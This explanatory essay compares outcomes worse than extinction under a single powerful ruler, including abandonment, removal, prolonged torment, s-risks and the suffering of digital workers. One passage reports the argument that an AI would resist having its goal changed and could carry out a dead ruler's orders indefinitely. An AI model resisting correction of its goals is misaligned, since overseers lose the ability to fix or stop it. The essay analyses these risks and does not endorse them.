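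DiGiovanni argues that preventing the worst futures is a fairly safe aim amid so much moral disagreement, because nearly everyone agrees that severe suffering is bad, while people disagree about what is good. The philosopher William MacAskill has used moral uncertainty to argue for preventing extinction instead, since survivors would have time to work out which view is right. DiGiovanni replies that the futures with vast suffering tend to be those in which ordinary human values no longer determine what happens. Under one secure ruler, even if everyone else reached the right moral conclusion, it would make no difference unless he listened to them.

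### Leaving people alone or abandoning them

People whom a ruler leaves alone would probably have lives worth living. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up and most adults farmed with hand tools, yet few people think it would have been better if humanity had died out in the Bronze Age. A population that kept its land, knowledge and freedom to trade could live better than people did then. So on most views being left alone is better than extinction, though it may be much worse than what the ruler could have provided.

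Abandonment is harder to judge because it covers very different conditions. A villager in Equatorial Guinea without clean water or an affordable doctor usually has a life worth living, but someone starving in a locked ward may not, at least in their last months.

The worst deprivation kills quickly. A person with no food usually dies within two or three months, and someone with type 1 diabetes who runs out of insulin may die within days or weeks. People can live for decades with bad water, poor food and no doctors, but they are usually less miserable than people in the worst deprivation. An indifferent ruler has no reason to keep anyone alive in the worst condition, so death tends to limit how long extreme misery lasts.

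The limit is weaker when people get just enough to survive and have children, because a population could then remain hungry for generations. France's asylum patients also show that an indifferent state can prolong starvation by issuing a ration too small to live on. But most of those patients died within a few years, and the state fed them at all only because it felt some obligation, which a completely indifferent ruler would not feel.

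Abandonment could also end in extinction. If a ruler's factories took nearly all the world's farmland and fresh water, the remaining people might become too few and too scattered to survive an epidemic or a run of bad harvests. Their numbers might instead stop falling once the remaining land could feed them, so extinction would probably require the ruler to take almost everything. If they died out, the result would be worse than a sudden, painless extinction only because of the misery they suffered first.

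If ten million abandoned people suffered for an average of three years before dying, they would endure 30 million years of misery in total. But that total would stop growing when the last of them died.

Someone who counted only suffering might think that leaving people alone was worse than abandoning them, because people who are left alone go on having children. If a population of ten million lived independently for 10,000 years, and each person spent 1 per cent of their time in misery as bad as starvation, the total would be a billion years of misery, more than thirty times the total for the abandoned population. Most people would still think the population left alone was better off, which is a reason to doubt that suffering is all that counts.

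### Removal compared with extinction

A ruler who killed all his subjects painlessly would leave them no worse off than extinction would, since they would lose the rest of their lives in either case. Many people still think the killing would be morally worse, because it would be murder, whereas an extinction caused by an asteroid would be nobody's fault.

Past removals have rarely been painless, and thousands of Cherokee died in theirs. But expulsion leaves many people alive, and even a massacre is usually over within months or years. Knutsson would treat the suffering and death in an extinction as a large number of personal disasters, like those in any other mass killing, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million only because there are more of them. On that view, killing a population of ten million does about a thousandth of the harm of killing ten billion people in the same way.

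Removal also differs from extinction because the ruler survives, perhaps with family, friends and a planet's worth of resources. Whether the future was worse than extinction would depend on what he did after the killing. If he replaced his subjects with happier creatures, a classical utilitarian might think the result better than extinction, but if the new creatures suffered, it could be far worse.

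### What could lift the limits on torment

Human cruelty has so far had limits. Victims die of their injuries, and their tormentors get old, lose power or run out of willing helpers. Macías, for example, ruled Equatorial Guinea for less than eleven years. Even people who believed that sinners deserved endless punishment could inflict little of it themselves.

Better medicine could remove the first of these limits, which is that victims die. An indifferent ruler would let a starving prisoner die, but one who wanted her to suffer would feed her and treat her injuries. If doctors or AI learned to stop ageing, he could keep her alive for centuries.

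The same medicine might keep the ruler alive. Even if it didn't, he could instruct his AI to continue after his death. DiGiovanni notes that an AI pursuing a goal generally has reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because the original goal would then be less likely to be achieved. An obedient AI might therefore follow the ruler's orders indefinitely, and no successor would be able to free the prisoners as Obiang freed Macías's.

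The number of victims could also grow. Knutsson observes that a fixed number of living beings could have horrible and very long lives, but their total misery would still be limited. The ability to create new beings removes that limit. Someone who could make conscious minds in a computer could copy a victim as easily as a file, without capturing, housing or feeding anyone.

A digital mind might also experience time much faster than people do. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would experience about 2,700 years in one day. Daniel describes an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which an operator named Matt wants a digital copy of a woman, Greta, to run her owner's home. When she refuses, he speeds up her time, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt only wants Greta to obey, but a sadist could use the same machine.

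The answer depends on whether software can suffer, which nobody knows. Daniel says most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for it in principle, while DiGiovanni calls the idea philosophically controversial. If only living brains can be conscious, a ruler who wanted billions of victims would have to breed, feed and house them.

### A small chance of torment against a large chance of neglect

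A small chance of something terrible can matter more than a large chance of something merely very bad. The two are usually compared by expected value, which is how bad each outcome would be multiplied by its probability.

The numbers in this example are invented. One unit of badness is a year of an abandoned person's misery, and a year of torment counts as ten units. Abandonment has a 90 per cent chance of happening and would kill ten million people after an average of three years of misery. Its expected badness is therefore 27 million units, or 90 per cent of 30 million. The last column gives the probability at which each kind of torment would have the same expected badness as abandonment.

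| Outcome | Victims | Years of suffering each | Badness per year | Total badness | Chance that matches a 90% chance of abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | 10 million | 3 | 1 | 30 million | – |
| Torment for the rest of an ordinary life | 100,000 | 30 | 10 | 30 million | 90% |
| Torment of people kept alive | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 billion | 0.27% |
| Torment of digital minds | 10 billion | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 trillion | about 1 in 37 million |

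If the ruler's victims die at the usual age, a small chance of torment doesn't outweigh a large chance of abandonment. If he can keep them alive for 10,000 years, any chance of torment above about one in 370 does. Herd's estimate of a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a horrible outcome would be well above that. If the victims are digital, almost any chance of torment worth discussing is enough to outweigh the chance of abandonment.

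These figures include suffering but not the good lives that people lose. If all ten million abandoned people died, and they and their descendants would otherwise have lived well for 10,000 years, the loss would be 100 billion good years. If a good year is as good as a year of abandonment is bad, a 90 per cent chance of abandonment would have an expected loss of about 90 billion units. The torment of 100,000 people for 10,000 years would total only 10 billion units, so it couldn't match that loss even if it were certain. The torment of the digital minds would match it at a probability of about 1 in 11,000.

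A classical utilitarian could therefore worry more about a ruler who lets people die out than about one who torments a few people forever. Someone who gives no weight to people who will never be born would worry more about the tormentor, if he could keep his victims alive.

### How likely torment is

This calculation is weak because nobody knows the probabilities. People can tell a 90 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance by watching how often things happen, but they could not use the record of past rulers to tell one in a million from one in a billion. When the answer depends on such a guess, someone can win the argument by making up a large enough number of victims.

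Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the version in Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, a stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite sum tomorrow. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance that he isn't, the expected gain is infinite. Most people would keep their money. One way to justify this is to ignore extremely small probabilities, though any cut-off seems arbitrary.

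The Center for Reducing Suffering admits that nobody can calculate the probability of an s-risk, but argues that it is too large to ignore because one could happen in many independent ways. If there were ten independent ways, each with a chance of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1 per cent. However, many of the proposed ways depend on the same assumption, such as that software can suffer, so they aren't fully independent. The argument also covers industrial farming and accidents as well as cruelty. It may show that vast suffering is a serious possibility, but it gives little reason to expect a ruler to inflict it deliberately.

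Even people who worry about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, mostly think cruelty is unlikely to cause them. In an essay drafted in 2024, Buhler wrote that it seems very unlikely by default that any agent would ever create suffering on that scale out of sadism. He also warned that publicising the danger might spread the ideas that lead to it. Daniel thinks evil intent is only a tiny part of what people should worry about. DiGiovanni notes that there is no direct evidence of s-risks and that most agents have reasons to shape the future for purposes other than suffering. 80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks in general are much less likely than extinction, but adds that it's hard to know, because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on reducing them.

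Buhler was writing about astronomical suffering, but a ruler could create an outcome worse than extinction for his victims on a much smaller scale. He would need only one prison and the desire to keep people in it. Many rulers have tortured people, though few clearly did it for its own sake, so this seems much more likely than an s-risk.

Some survey evidence also suggests that the motive is not very rare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports on a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11 and 14 per cent agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering for ever. The same respondents also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserved this.

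The survey included several questions about the same idea, so it is better evidence than Althaus's small pilot. But respondents could agree without having to act on their answers, and some religious respondents may have been defending a doctrine about God rather than proposing a policy. A ruler who had to give the order might find that he couldn't, or might decide that a century of punishment was enough. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that a ruler would build a hell, but it suggests that one in 37 million is too low.

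One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* thought the worst dangers came from fanatics and malevolent people, because someone who only wanted to conquer would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever. Such a conqueror might also be more willing to compromise.

### When indifference causes suffering on a vast scale

Two of Baumann's three kinds of s-risk are agential and natural. Agential s-risks come from someone who intends to cause harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or revenge. Tormenting a population would belong here if it happened on a large enough scale. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no powerful agent causes, such as that of wild animals on many planets. Baumann considers these less worrying, partly because there is no sign of life beyond Earth.

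Incidental s-risks arise when the most efficient way to achieve a goal causes suffering as a side effect, and the person pursuing the goal either doesn't care about the suffering or isn't willing to sacrifice enough to avoid it. Baumann puts indifference in this group, while 80,000 Hours lists it with hatred under agential s-risks. Baumann's version is more useful for thinking about rulers, because an indifferent ruler would stop causing pain if a painless method became more efficient, while a hateful one would not.

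Factory farming is the clearest existing example of suffering on a huge scale that hardly anyone involved wants. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. The animals suffer because crowding them together makes meat cheap, and because they can't resist or complain in a way that customers have to hear.

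These animals are useful and not threatening, which is also how Leopold II saw the people of the Congo. Digital minds could be in the same position. A ruler who no longer needed human workers would still want work done. If conscious, obedient AI systems did that work, he would need them but have no reason to fear them.

When people of no use to a ruler die of hunger, he has no reason to replace them, so their misery ends. This limit on neglect would not protect useful workers who can be copied, because their owner makes another copy when one breaks down. He may also keep making more of them as his economy grows, even if he never thinks about what their lives are like.

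Digital workers might suffer if they were trained with punishment as well as reward. Baumann points out that evolution gave animals pain, which suggests that using both may help minds learn efficiently. Daniel worries that the first generation of conscious software might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language, so its makers might hurt it without noticing. A ruler might also simulate people in detail to predict what his rivals would do or to test a new policy. If the simulated people were conscious, they would suffer in a simulated famine.

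Neglect could cause as much suffering as deliberate torment. If a ruler ran a trillion digital workers, and each spent 1 per cent of its time in pain as bad as torment, the total pain would equal that of ten billion minds in constant torment. This would not require anyone to be a sadist, so a person who thinks sadism on that scale is very unlikely could still think this outcome fairly likely.

DiGiovanni compares such workers to slaves, whose owners mostly didn't aim to make them suffer but allowed it because they gave them no moral weight. The comparison understates how much of the suffering was deliberate. Owners whipped people to make them work, which is cruelty as a means, like the terror in the Congo. A programmer who deliberately hurts a conscious program to make it learn faster is also being cruel, not indifferent.

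There are also good reasons to think digital workers might not suffer on a vast scale. They may not be conscious at all. If they are, it may be easy to design them to feel little or no pain, and DiGiovanni thinks vast suffering of this kind would then be unlikely by default. Happy workers might even be more productive. But designing them this way would require finding out what they felt, and an indifferent ruler would have no reason to do that unless their suffering slowed the work.

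As a ruler grew richer, he could keep a fixed number of human subjects comfortable with a smaller share of his income, but the share needed to treat these digital workers kindly would not shrink in the same way, because their number could grow along with his income. If a painless design made every digital worker 1 per cent slower, he would lose 1 per cent of their output whether he had a million workers or a trillion. A ruler who cared only slightly about suffering might therefore keep every human being in comfort and still reject the painless design.
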